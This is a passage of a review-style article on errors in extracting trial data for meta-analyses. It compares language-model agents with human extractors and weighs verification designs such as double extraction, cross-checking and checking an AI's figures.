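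An agent that retrieves only selected passages can't establish that an item is "not reported", because that is a claim about the whole document. Nor can it do so if the parser lost a table or the supplement is missing. In these cases the agent should enter "not found", and a person should check. Cochrane also recommends a "cannot tell" option for items that the article mentions too unclearly to settle, so that the team knows to ask the investigators. *Data collection form*, a template for reviews of randomised trials, has extractors mark missing information as unclear or not described. For an agent, that label is too broad, because it doesn't show whether the agent searched the right places.

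Simmons and colleagues separated some of these cases when they tested a retrieval system on 173 items from 24 public health studies. They counted eight items as missing data because the system returned nothing or found nothing relevant in the retrieved passages. Seven of those eight concerned the study period. They classed another six items as "not stated in article" and two as invented. For the study period, the system sometimes returned the dates the journal received or accepted the manuscript.

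The instructions can also lead an agent to fill a gap. When the prompt about participants asked LLaMa 3-70B to describe any relevant subgroups, the model sometimes inferred subgroups that the study had not described. Newer models may do this less, but wording such as "if the article reports any" is easy to add.

### What repeated runs can show

Running the same extraction several times can reveal an ambiguous question before anyone checks the answers. Suppose an item asks for the "number of people in the exercise arm" of the hip fracture trial. An agent might return 100 in some runs, 96 in others and 81 in the rest, because the article uses all three numbers for different purposes. If the item instead asks for the "number analysed for death at 12 months", every run should return 96.

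Long and colleagues recommend running the question several times, adding definitions or examples, and running it again. If the answers converge, the wording was probably the problem. If they still vary, the question may have several defensible answers, and people need to decide how to handle it. Across the 17 questions, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with itself correlated at 0.85 with its agreement with the reviewers, so the questions on which its answers varied were mostly those on which it also disagreed with the reviewers.

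Other tests found that consistency depends on the item being extracted. When Simmons and colleagues ran each extraction ten times, the most common answer appeared in 94% of runs for study design but only 52% for the intervention studied, although they counted differences in wording as different answers. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), eight runs on one paper gave more similar answers to questions about what data the modellers had used than to questions about why they had used it. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports that GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of 1,019 assessments, and that this share ranged from 32% to 90% across domains of bias.

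Agreement between runs does not show that an answer is right. Romanov and colleagues had seven models judge whether ten papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown models of brain tissue) met 23 reporting criteria, with five runs per model. Two human reviewers assessed the same papers against these criteria and agreed on 79.1% of the judgements. Where the reviewers agreed, the models' majority answer matched theirs as follows.

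| Split between the five runs | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 93.2% |
| 4 to 1 | 65.0% |
| 3 to 2 | 55.2% |

A split vote is a useful warning, since 55.2% accuracy is little better than chance on a yes-or-no question. But about 7% of the unanimous answers were also wrong by the reviewers' standard. In the same researchers' test on troponin, 4.4% of items were wrong in all five runs.

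Repeated runs share the same model, definition and parsed text, so a flaw in any of them can affect every run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 extra samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a detector that looks for variation between answers scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

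The same paper cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions for which more than 80% of its answers agreed. An extraction agent has the source, so it should do much better. But the paper also finds that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent, so unanimous runs may be a weaker sign of accuracy in reasoning models. Different models can also share errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all got the same 6 of 46 science questions wrong.

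Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one model doesn't help much either. It had little effect on the risk-of-bias ratings, and in the organoid test the majority vote of five runs agreed with the reviewers barely more often than a single run did.

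## Errors that pass a check against the source text

A data item such as "deaths in the exercise arm at 12 months" specifies an outcome, an arm and a time point, and the review's protocol usually adds a population, such as everyone randomised. An agent can quote the paper exactly and copy the number correctly but enter it under the wrong outcome, arm, time point or population. The error passes a check against the source text because the quotation matches the paper and contains the value. This is one way a system like EviSearch can cite a passage for every value and still score only 91.70% for accuracy.

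In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system built around this problem. It identifies each result by its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of analysis, and a filter discards any result containing a number without a retrievable location in the source. They tested the system on ten reviews, whose trials reported 195 of the results to be extracted. Before filtering, it produced 209 complete results, of which 174 were correct. The filter removed ten results, including four correct ones. Of the remaining 199, 29 (14.6%) were wrong, although every number in them had a valid source location.

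The filter confirms that the cited passage exists, not that it contains the number, so checking for the number as well might have caught some of the 29 wrong results. But another experiment suggests that source checks are a poor guide to this kind of error. The researchers removed the instructions on which facts the model could use for each result and which it could not, such as numbers from other time points, populations or arms. Wrong results rose from 29 to 40, while the share of numbers with a valid source location fell only from 95.7% to 95.4%.

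### Real numbers in the wrong cell

One telemonitoring meta-analysis, for example, reversed the arms of a trial. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions for Patients* (Kitsiou, Paré and Jaana, 2013) found the error by comparing the extracted data with the original trial report. Correcting it raised the pooled risk ratio from 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.87) to 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93). The meta-analysis had not reported duplicate data extraction.

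If an AI swaps the counts for a trial's two arms, both numbers would still pass a text match because both appear in the source. A longer quotation doesn't necessarily help, since software would accept either number for either arm if the quotation contained both. A person would notice the swap in a sentence that names the arms, but might miss it in a table row that doesn't.

In the telemonitoring case, the wrong entry probably looked more plausible than the right one, so a reviewer looking for outliers would have been more likely to question the right one. Swapping the event counts of two similar-sized arms inverts the risk ratio, turning 2 into 0.5. Correcting the swap raised the pooled ratio, so the trial must have found more admissions with telemonitoring. If the trial carried a tenth of the weight, its true ratio was about 1.4, and the swap turned this into 0.72, almost exactly the published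 pooled ratio. That would also explain why the trials' results looked less consistent after the correction.

A language model can also accept misplaced entries. In the planted-error experiment in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited page numbers to support entries in swapped columns and rows.

An agent can take data from the wrong time point, as happened with SELECT2, a trial of removing blood clots through a catheter after a large stroke. The trial's report gives deaths in hospital (42 of 178 people with clot removal and 44 of 174 without) and deaths by 90 days (68 of 177 and 71 of 171). When Xie and colleagues asked for deaths at 90 days, the general-purpose agent OpenHands CLI entered the hospital deaths instead and still labelled them as 90-day deaths in its final report. The risk ratio is 0.93 either way, so the result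 would not have looked odd. But fewer people had died in hospital than by 90 days, so the trial would get only about half its proper weight in a meta-analysis.

An agent can get the population wrong in the same way. Suppose the hip fracture article also reported 3 deaths among the 70 people who attended most of the exercise sessions. The agent could enter 3 and 70 and support them with an accurate quotation, although the review needs the figures for everyone randomised. Li and colleagues describe a real case in which a model reported the share of men in a whole trial (10%) instead of the share in the intervention group (5%).

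The agent might use the wrong outcome definition, such as entering deaths from heart disease when the item asks for deaths from any cause. It might also use the wrong unit. If an article reports a walking speed of 0.82 metres per second and the form asks for metres per minute, the agent might enter 0.82 instead of 49.2.

### Choosing between results and reading beyond the quotation

Sometimes several results in a paper fit the data item, and the right one depends on the review protocol. If the hip fracture investigators had tested walking at both a normal and a fast pace, an agent could quote either mean accurately and still have the wrong one. Xie and colleagues' system records each reported result with its arms, outcome, time point and population, then selects the one that fits the protocol. If it can't narrow them to one, it leaves the item unresolved.

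A quotation can also leave out something that changes the meaning of the number. The 8 in a table of deaths might have a footnote excluding two people who died before their first exercise session. An agent that quotes only the cell and its labels would miss the footnote. The PDF also doesn't include a correction published separately or a later article reporting two more deaths.

When a definition is ambiguous, the entry may be a reasonable answer to the question as written. The hip fracture article contains a quotation supporting each of the three possible answers to "number of people in the exercise arm". To prevent such errors, the agent that drafts definitions in Ahuja and colleagues' EviSearch attaches questions to the unclear ones, and the table's owner answers them before extraction starts.

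### One trial counted as two

An extraction table can also contain the same patients twice, even when every number is correct. *Overstating the evidence* describes a meta-analysis of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease that included both a trial and an article combining that trial with another.

In another of its examples, reviewers doing a meta-analysis of antibiotics for ear infections entered one trial as two comparisons, apparently with 375 and 386 patients. The trial had 178 and 189 patients on two long courses of antibiotics and 197 on a short course. Adding the 197 to each of the other groups gives 375 and 386, so the reviewers seem to have counted the short-course patients twice, which made the total 761 instead of 564.

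*Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicates in six meta-analyses by Korean authors, or 6.9% of those examined. Only two of the six had enough data to recalculate the pooled effect without the duplicates. It fell from 2.14 to 2.01 in one and did not change in the other. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* cites a larger effect, in which covert duplicates made a treatment look 23% more beneficial than it was. It also lists signs that two articles describe the same patients, including matching registration numbers, recruitment dates, sample sizes, eligibility criteria and authors.

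An agent can search for these signs, but it won't always connect the reports. In five reviews, Xie and colleagues' system found every report for 22 of 25 studies.

### Errors in the source itself

Reviewers check for serious mistakes or invented data in a trial report mainly by searching for retractions. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled retracted trials. When they recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without those trials, the pooled effect changed direction in 8.4%, changed statistical significance in 16.0%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%. Changes were more likely in meta-analyses with few trials. These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included at least one retracted trial.

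Reviewers who search for retractions during extraction should search again before they publish, because journals can take years to retract a trial. In the same study, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of retractions took more than seven years. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

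Some unreliable trials never get a retraction notice. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. It has 21 checks: three for notices such as retractions, five for the trial's conduct and governance, two for its text and figures, and 11 for its results. The reviewer then decides whether there are no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The tool sets no fixed number of problems that makes a trial untrustworthy, and it generally can't distinguish fraud from honest error.

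The 40 people who tested a draft took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, the recommended two reviewers would spend about 15 hours in total on ten trials. Wilkinson and colleagues advise doing this before extraction, so that no one extracts data from trials the reviewers will exclude.

An extraction agent probably won't raise such doubts unless asked. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models and experts answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. On questions about methods, the models often failed to consider potential errors in the papers.

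### Further checks

The table gives a further check for each error. Some checks need only a few lines of code, while others require a person or a search outside the paper.

| Error | Further check | What the check still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arm | Recalculate the percentages and the effect, and compare them with those in the text | Swaps in papers that print only counts |
| Wrong time point | Confirm that cumulative counts never fall, and compare with the time points in the trial register | A plausible count from another time, if the form has only one time point |
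| Wrong population | Add subgroups up to the total, and compare the number analysed across outcomes | Populations of similar size |
| Wrong unit | Set plausibility limits for each item | Units that give similar numbers, such as pounds and kilograms for weight loss |
| Wrong outcome definition | Compare with the definition in the methods section and the register | Outcomes that the investigators never defined clearly |
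| Result chosen against the protocol | List all eligible results and record the rule for choosing one | Results missing from the list, and choices the protocol doesn't cover |
| Unread footnote, correction or later report | Quote footnotes with the cell, and search for corrections and linked reports | Corrections that appear after the search, and reports with no visible link |
| Two reports of one trial counted as two | Compare registration numbers, recruitment dates, sample sizes and authors | Reports that overlap only partly or conceal the overlap |
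| Ambiguous definition | Have a second extractor work from the written definition alone | An unintended reading that both extractors share |
| Error or fabrication in the source | Search for retractions and assess the trial's trustworthiness | Problems that nobody has noticed, and invented data that look normal |

Arithmetic checks are easy to run, but each catches only certain errors. Suppose the hip fracture article reports 8 deaths in the exercise arm, 14 in usual care, and 22 in total. If an agent enters a three-month count of 3 for the exercise arm and the correct 14 for usual care, the sum is 17, and the software flags it. If the agent swaps the 8 and the 14, the sum is still 22, but a percentage check would catch the error, because 14 of 96 is 14.6% and the article would report 8.3% for the exercise arm. If the agent swaps the whole columns, the group sizes and percentages move with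 the counts, so both checks pass. The software then has to compare the direction of the result with the text, for example with a statement that fewer people died in the exercise arm.

Plausibility limits work best for large mistakes, such as more deaths than patients or a walking speed 60 times too low. They would not have caught the error in SELECT2, because 42 deaths among 178 people with large strokes is plausible.

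A trial register such as ClinicalTrials.gov provides a second account of the trial's arms, outcomes and time points, and sometimes its results. If the register and the article differ, a person has to find out why, since either could be wrong. Many of the trials that most need this check were not registered. Xu and colleagues identified 1,330 retracted trials, of which only 249 (18.7%) had a registration.

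A second extraction can catch most of these errors in principle, but two extractors often make mistakes on the same items. In the knee surgery test in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of 384 items and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. Both were wrong on 15, and Gemini was fully correct on only nine of the 25 items that GPT-5.2 got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on only one or two items. Some items may have been hard, and the reference standard may have been wrong on a few.

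A second extraction also can't reveal an error in the paper, since both extractors will copy it faithfully.

### How often language models make each error

The best figures for misplaced results come from Tan and D'Souza (2026), *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, who had GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL extract statistical associations from 52 papers in five fields. In 688 of 4,430 wrong entries (15.5%), the model had swapped the predictor and the outcome, which is similar to reversing two trial arms. In a narrower set of tasks, 518 of 2,403 wrong entries (21.6%) matched a real pair of variables with the wrong statistical method, effect size or condition. Most of these came from papers that analysed the same variables several times.

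These percentages are shares of the wrong entries, so they don't show how often a model misplaces a result overall. The papers also reported correlations and similar measures, not comparisons between trial arms, and the prompts asked for every association without naming the variables. A form that specifies the arm, outcome and time point should produce fewer such errors, although SELECT2 shows that such a form doesn't prevent them all.

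Wrong units seem uncommon. Of the 2,726 wrong entries in Li and colleagues' tests, 163 (6%) had the wrong units and another 267 were too vague. Most of the rest were wrong values, a category that includes numbers from the wrong group. The tests used older models, but there is no obvious reason why newer ones would make more unit errors.

Errors may cluster in participant numbers, perhaps because trial reports contain so many of them. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* reports that Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and that 79 of these errors concerned participant numbers. It attributes most of the 98 errors to Claude failing to infer numbers that were only implied in the article, and the rest to Claude failing to recognise printed numbers, so some of the errors may have been omissions.

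None of these studies gives separate frequencies for wrong time points, populations or outcome definitions, and Oami and colleagues combine all three in their "incorrect" category. Xie and colleagues trace a few errors in detail but don't classify the 29 wrong results by cause. These error analyses also don't count results chosen against the protocol, unread footnotes, trials entered twice or errors due to an ambiguous definition. For human reviewers, the audit of adverse-event reviews does give a figure for reversed arms, 1.9% of the faulty trials.

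A team could collect the missing figures itself by recording a cause for each correction it makes, using the classes in the table.

### Omissions

A check of supporting quotations can't find omissions, because an empty cell has no quotation. Xie and colleagues' test of the agent system Manalyzer is an extreme example. The trials reported 195 results, and the system failed to deliver at least 131 of them in full. It delivered 64 complete results, of which 63 were correct. Someone who checked only those 64 would have found one mistake and missed all the omissions.

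Changing the model can reduce the number of wrong results but increase the number of missed ones. When Xie and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-6.1 Terra, their own system went from 170 right and 29 wrong results to 134 right and 10 wrong. All five systems they compared recovered fewer results with the new model, although four delivered a larger share of right results. A team that checked only filled cells would have concluded that the new model was better.

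In Oami and colleagues' first session with the basic prompt, three models from 2024 made about 250 errors on outcome data, 224 of which were missing values. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, each of four models left out 64 to 68 points that experts had included, but made at most seven statements that the papers didn't support. Most of the omissions were minor.

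Models may be especially likely to omit results from papers that report many. Tan and D'Souza report that the models they tested recovered 45% of the associations in papers with one to five associations and 32% in papers with more than 30. These figures are hard to interpret because both models score zero on the same task in the main results.

A few empty cells can make it impossible to calculate a result in a meta-analysis. For one measure of recovery after a stroke, the coding agent Codex CLI returned data from only one of six trials, which was too little to pool. It also entered "not reported" for deaths at 90 days in SELECT2, although the trial's report contains the number.

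A reviewer can look for omissions by comparing the empty cells with the outcomes listed in the paper's methods section and in the trial register. If the investigators planned to measure deaths at 90 days and that cell is empty, the reviewer should search the paper again. The number may be absent from the paper, since investigators don't always publish every outcome they planned. A second extraction also helps, but both extractors can leave out the same details. In the knee surgery test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both only partly correct on 28 of the 384 items. They gave the same answer on nearly all of those 28, so comparing their tables would have shown no difference on the items where they matched.

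## Which verification designs reduce error among human extractors

A second person can check an extraction table in two main ways. In single extraction with verification, the checker sees the first person's entries and changes any that look wrong. In independent double extraction, the second person starts from an empty form, and the pair then compares the two tables and settles the differences.

A verifier checking another person's extraction may accept a wrong entry because it looks plausible. Two people extracting independently may make the same mistake, or notice a difference and settle on the wrong value. Double extraction also takes longer than verification, because both people fill in the whole form.

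Two randomised trials have compared these designs directly. A third measured errors before and after pairs of students compared their work.

### Double extraction against a verifier

*Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction* (Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues, 2006) compared the two methods using 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. According to the study plan, *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, both reviewers in one pair would extract every trial independently, while in the other pair one would extract and the other verify. Each pair resolved disagreements by discussion or with a third person. The researchers then compared both final tables with a reference standard that one reviewer had extracted and an experienced statistician had verified.

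In *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, the error rate was 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent double extraction, which took 49 minutes longer on average. Verification left 52.9% more wrong values than double extraction but only 6.6% more omissions, and the difference in omissions could easily be chance. Double extraction therefore seems to have reduced mainly wrong values. These figures and the overall rates imply that omissions made up about two-thirds of the errors that remained after double extraction.

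This is fairly weak evidence for double extraction. The study covered one topic and involved only four people, so differences in skill could account for part of the gap of 3.2 percentage points. The gap also had little effect on the results. In all six meta-analyses, the two methods gave similar pooled estimates that did not differ significantly from the reference standard.

### A correct number with the wrong label

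Later papers conflict in how they describe the difference that Buscemi and colleagues found. The original abstract reports a relative difference of 21.7%, which is consistent with the error rates, since 17.7 is about 22% more than 14.5.

*Frequency of data extraction errors* copies the 21.7% correctly, and a note to its table defines "RD" as relative difference. But its text calls the same number a "risk difference", which usually means an absolute difference. The absolute difference can't be 21.7 points, because the higher of the two error rates was 17.7%.

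The original study compared double extraction with extraction by one person plus a verifier, so it did not measure how many errors one person makes with nobody checking. De Cassai and colleagues leave out the verifier when they write that relying on a single extractor can lead to 21% more errors than double extraction. The figure is about right for the comparison the study made.

De Cassai and colleagues write that double extraction nearly doubles the time. The original abstract gives a relative difference of 36.1%, while Saldanha and colleagues describe double extraction as taking about 50% longer. These two figures are compatible, because if verification took 36.1% less time than double extraction, then double extraction took 56% longer than verification. With a gap of 49 minutes, verification would take about 87 minutes and double extraction about 136.

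*Frequency of data extraction errors* reports a 28.0% agreement rate for the two methods, but this figure may also be mislabelled and would fit as a rate of disagreement. With error rates of 17.7% and 14.5%, both tables would have been right on at least 67.8% of items. Agreement could be as low as 28.0% only if the researchers counted many correct answers as disagreements because they were worded differently.

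An agent could copy the 21.7% exactly from a real sentence in the later review and still record an absolute difference that nobody found. A second extractor working from the same sentence would probably agree. To catch the error, someone would have to open the original paper or notice that the difference is larger than either error rate.

### The Data Abstraction Assistant trial

Saldanha and colleagues planned a larger trial in 2016. Its 26 pairs extracted data from 48 articles on preventing falls, cholesterol-lowering antibodies, exercise for cancer survivors, and omega-3 fatty acids for depression. In each pair, one person had written at least three published reviews and the other had written fewer. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of three approaches, in random order.

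In two of the three approaches, the less experienced partner extracted the data, and the more experienced one verified the entries and could change any of them. In one of these two, the extractor also used the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that displays the article beside the form. *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025) describes how extractors place flags in the article to link it to the entries on the form. The verifier could see these flags. In the third approach, both partners extracted the data independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The rules did not allow a third person to settle disagreements.

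Two of the researchers had prepared the answer key by independent extraction and adjudication. Omissions counted as errors. The table shows the final results, published in 2019, and converts the error rates to the number of errors on a form of median length (121 items).

| Approach | Items in error | Errors per 121 items | Time per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification with source links | 17% | 21 | 20 minutes longer than ordinary verification |
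| Ordinary verification | 16% | 19 | Shortest |
| Independent double extraction | 15% | 18 | 46 minutes longer than verification with source links |

The odds of an error were 1.12 times as high with source links as with double extraction (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.22). If the error rate with double extraction is 15%, that adds about 1.5 percentage points. The odds were 1.08 times as high with source links as with ordinary verification (0.99 to 1.17). Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that the odds with ordinary verification were about 1.04 times those with double extraction, a difference small enough to be chance.

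Based on these times, double extraction took about 66 minutes longer per article than ordinary verification, and it avoided roughly one error on a 121-item form. For a review of 30 trials, that would mean about 36 fewer errors for 33 extra hours of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those errors are in numbers used in the meta-analysis. The researchers concluded that double extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

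Double extraction had a smaller advantage here than in the melatonin study, perhaps because the verifier was always the more experienced partner. In the melatonin study, the plan was for people to take turns in the two roles.

### Why source links did not reduce errors

The trial provided no evidence that linking entries to the article made verification more accurate. For an error rate of 16%, the confidence interval corresponds to anything from a reduction of only about 0.1 percentage points with source links to an increase of about 2 points.

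One possible explanation is that links have the same limits as an agent's quotations. They lead the verifier to the passage the extractor used, even if it is the wrong one, and an omitted value has no link. The trial did not test this explanation, and some pairs may instead have been unfamiliar with the software.

Verification with source links also took 20 minutes longer than ordinary verification (95% confidence interval 1 to 40), presumably because the extractor had to place the flags. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an earlier conference report of the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, reported about 90 minutes per study for both kinds of verification and 142 for double extraction. On those figures, the saving in the title came from using verification, because pairs without the software saved just as much time.

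Links record where each value came from, which helps anyone who later updates or audits the review. That is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show that they help verifiers find more errors. The effect may differ for people checking an agent's output, since the agent supplies the quotations and nobody has to spend time placing flags.

### Experience and adjudication

*Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?* (E, Saldanha and colleagues) compared the partners' separate work in the double-extraction part of the trial. The less experienced partners made errors on 21% of items and the more experienced ones on 19%.

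The difference was larger for outcomes and results, where the more experienced partners had about half the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.82). For baseline characteristics, such as participants' ages, their odds of an error may have been higher (odds ratio 1.42, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.06).

Outcome items were much harder to extract than other items. E and colleagues report 45% omissions and 5% wrong values, apparently as shares of all outcome items, so about half of these items were missing or wrong. If less experienced extractors made errors on half of them, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that more experienced extractors made errors on about 35%.

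The conference report concludes that extractors' experience matters. The journal version, which reports the same trial and odds ratios, concludes that experience matters little and that adjudication reduces errors. The first conclusion seems more useful for a meta-analysis because its evidence comes from the outcome items, which are the ones reviewers pool. But those are only one of three kinds of item in a secondary analysis.

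Other research on experience is mixed. Horton and colleagues had people with minimal, moderate and substantial experience extract data from three studies of insomnia treatment. Mean error rates ranged from 28.3% to 31.2%, with no significant difference between the groups. Experience may have saved time, as the groups took an average of 211, 180 and 173 minutes, from least to most overall experience, but these differences could also be chance. In Tendal and colleagues' study of scores on scales, pairs of experienced methodologists got closely matching results for 61% of trials and pairs of PhD students for 46%. That study measured agreement, so it can't show which group was more accurate.

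The evidence for adjudication is that the partners' error rates fell from 19% and 21% to 15% after they discussed their differences, a reduction of roughly a quarter.

That is much less than double extraction could achieve in theory. If the partners' errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 4% of items (21% of 19%), and settling every difference correctly would have left no more errors than that. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have been shared by both partners or made by choosing the wrong value when they disagreed. Shared omissions are a likely cause. The strict answer key may also have counted some reasonable readings as errors.

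Verification also removed fewer errors than Saldanha and colleagues expected. When planning the trial, they assumed that less experienced extractors would make errors on 24% of items and that verifiers would catch half of those errors. If the first drafts in the verification groups had errors on 21% of items, as in the double-extraction group, ordinary verification removed only about a quarter of the errors.

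### Cross-checking by students

The highest error rates come from a trial of 100 postgraduate students in China (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*). A preprint with the same title (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail.

Each student worked alone on ten trials of amoxicillin and ten trials of surgery for broken wrists, in random order. For each trial, they extracted four numbers about one harm (diarrhoea for amoxicillin, infection for surgery). The researchers then randomly assigned 86 of the students to 43 pairs. The partners compared their tables, marked the disagreements and discussed them until they agreed.

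| Measure | Working alone | After cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials with at least one error | 64.65% | 44.88% |
| Surgery trials with at least one error | 59.90% | 39.54% |
| Wrong numbers, drug trials | 36.31% | 24.07% |
| Wrong numbers, surgery trials | 34.14% | 20.81% |
| All trials with a numerical error | 52.12% | 29.54% |
| All trials with numbers in the wrong arm | 10.15% | 12.67% |

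Counting errors per trial makes the first two rows look worse, but about a third of the individual numbers were wrong as well.

The participants probably explain much of the rest. Some were still learning to do systematic reviews, and most were reading in a second language. They spent a median of less than nine minutes on each trial in the first round. Students with experience made errors on 53.0% of trials, compared with 68.0% for those without. Everyone in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial had extracted data before, so a little experience may help beginners more than further experience helps experienced extractors.

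Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the students' error rates. Zhu and colleagues accepted numbers for all randomised participants or only for those who followed the protocol, even when a student mixed the two. They also chose harms with fairly clear definitions. The students' error rates are a poor guide to those in published reviews, where Xu and colleagues found identifiable wrong numbers in 8.7% of trials.

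Many errors survived because the partners either shared them or settled on the wrong number. If their errors had been independent, both students would have been wrong on about 13% of the numbers from drug trials and 12% of those from surgery trials. After cross-checking, 24% and 21% were still wrong. Cross-checking took the pairs a median of 27 minutes, or less than three minutes per trial, which is enough to discuss the disagreements but leaves little time to reread the articles.

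Cross-checking did not reduce the number of trials with data in the wrong arm, which rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that students concentrated on whether the numbers were right and overlooked which arm they belonged to. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers put each trial in only one category. A trial with both kinds of error could have moved from "numerical" to "wrong arm" once the students corrected the numbers.

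The study randomised which set of trials each student extracted first, but it did not randomise the comparison between working alone and working in pairs, because cross-checking always came last. No group spent the same time rechecking its own work, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look rather than from having a partner.

Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider triple extraction, but none of these trials tested it.

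### How well the evidence supports each feature

The best-supported claim is that having two people compare and correct their work reduces errors. After discussion, the error rate fell by about a quarter in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial and by more than a third in the student trial, counting individual numbers. The size of the effect is uncertain because both figures come from before-and-after comparisons.

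The evidence for keeping the extractors independent is weaker. Both direct comparisons favoured double extraction over ordinary verification, by about 1 point in one study and 3.2 points in the other, which had only four people. A reviewer can reasonably expect a small benefit from independence, but these trials don't show that verification is a poor method.

No trial isolated the effect of returning to the source. Such a trial would have to compare pairs of extractors who must reopen the article for every disagreement with pairs who may settle disagreements from memory. The case for returning to the source is mostly logical, since a disagreement shows that at least one entry needs checking and extractors can check the article to see which is right. Source links made this easier but did not reduce errors, though verifiers with a link may still not read beyond the linked passage.

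No trial compared discussion between partners with a decision by a third person. The melatonin study allowed a third person to decide and the Data Abstraction Assistant trial did not, but the studies differed in too many other ways to attribute differences in their results to that rule.

It is also unclear how often the better design would change a meta-analysis. Zaror, Kum and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of data extraction by a single reviewer on effect estimates*, knew of no evidence comparing pooled results from one reviewer's data with those from data agreed by two reviewers. They planned to compare the two using COVID-19 treatment trials, with a separately cleaned dataset as the reference standard.

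### What Cochrane requires

Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently, and calls this "highly desirable" for study characteristics. In both cases, reviewers should decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. The Cochrane Handbook also recommends independent extraction for anything that requires subjective interpretation, which would include most judged values.

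When two extractors disagree, the Handbook advises them to discuss it first, since one of them has usually made a simple mistake. If that fails, a third person can decide. The next step is to ask the study's investigators, and if they can't resolve the disagreement, the review should report it. The Handbook also recommends keeping the original entries alongside the agreed ones. If an item keeps causing disagreements in the first few studies, its instructions may need rewriting.

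These requirements go further than the trials alone justify. The Handbook cites only one direct comparison of the two designs, the melatonin study, and evidence that extraction errors are common. The chapter was last updated in October 2019, the year the Data Abstraction Assistant results appeared. Still, the stricter rule for outcome data makes sense, because these items had the most errors in that trial and are used directly in the meta-analysis.

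Another mandatory standard requires reviewers to compare the size and direction of each effect in the review with those reported in the study. This check can catch swapped arms, an error that cross-checking did not reduce among the students.

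## Having people check an agent's values

In trials where one person checked another's data extraction, the checker removed only some of the errors. People may do better or worse when checking an agent. The agent's supporting quotations should help, but checkers' opinions of AI may also affect their decisions. A checker can accept a wrong value (undercorrection) or reject a right one (overcorrection).

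### How well people catch an AI's errors

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a large experiment from outside systematic reviews, measured both kinds of mistake. In it, 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each screen showed a table and one figure, such as a company's Scope 3 emissions in 2020, with a statement that an AI had extracted it. The participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions. The task is much like checking a trial's results table, with a scope and a year in place of an arm and a time point.

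The study used no AI. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so they could control which ones were wrong and how, and they modelled the errors on ones language models had made in similar reports. Each participant saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about 67% of the seven correctly. Accepting every figure would have scored 43%, and rejecting every figure 57%.

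Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Figure shown | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 18% |
| A number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% | About 23% |
| Wrong under the task's written rules | 31% | 69% |
| Right, but only to someone who knows how companies report Scope 2 | 21% | 79% |

In a table from the company BlackBerry, the first three rows show undercorrection and the last shows overcorrection. If the four wrong figures included one of each error (wrong digits, wrong year, wrong scope and broken rule), participants accepted about a third of them. In that case, given their total score, they accepted the other two right figures about 90% of the time.

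Participants did best on numbers with wrong digits, which software can also find because they usually don't appear in the source. A number from the wrong cell passes a text match, and almost a quarter of participants missed it with the table in front of them. More than two-thirds missed the error that depended on a rule, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In a systematic review, the equivalent would be a death count from the wrong analysis population, or an outcome that doesn't meet the protocol's definition. Experienced reviewers should know their own protocol better than these participants knew emissions reporting, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that people will reliably catch errors that a grounding check misses.

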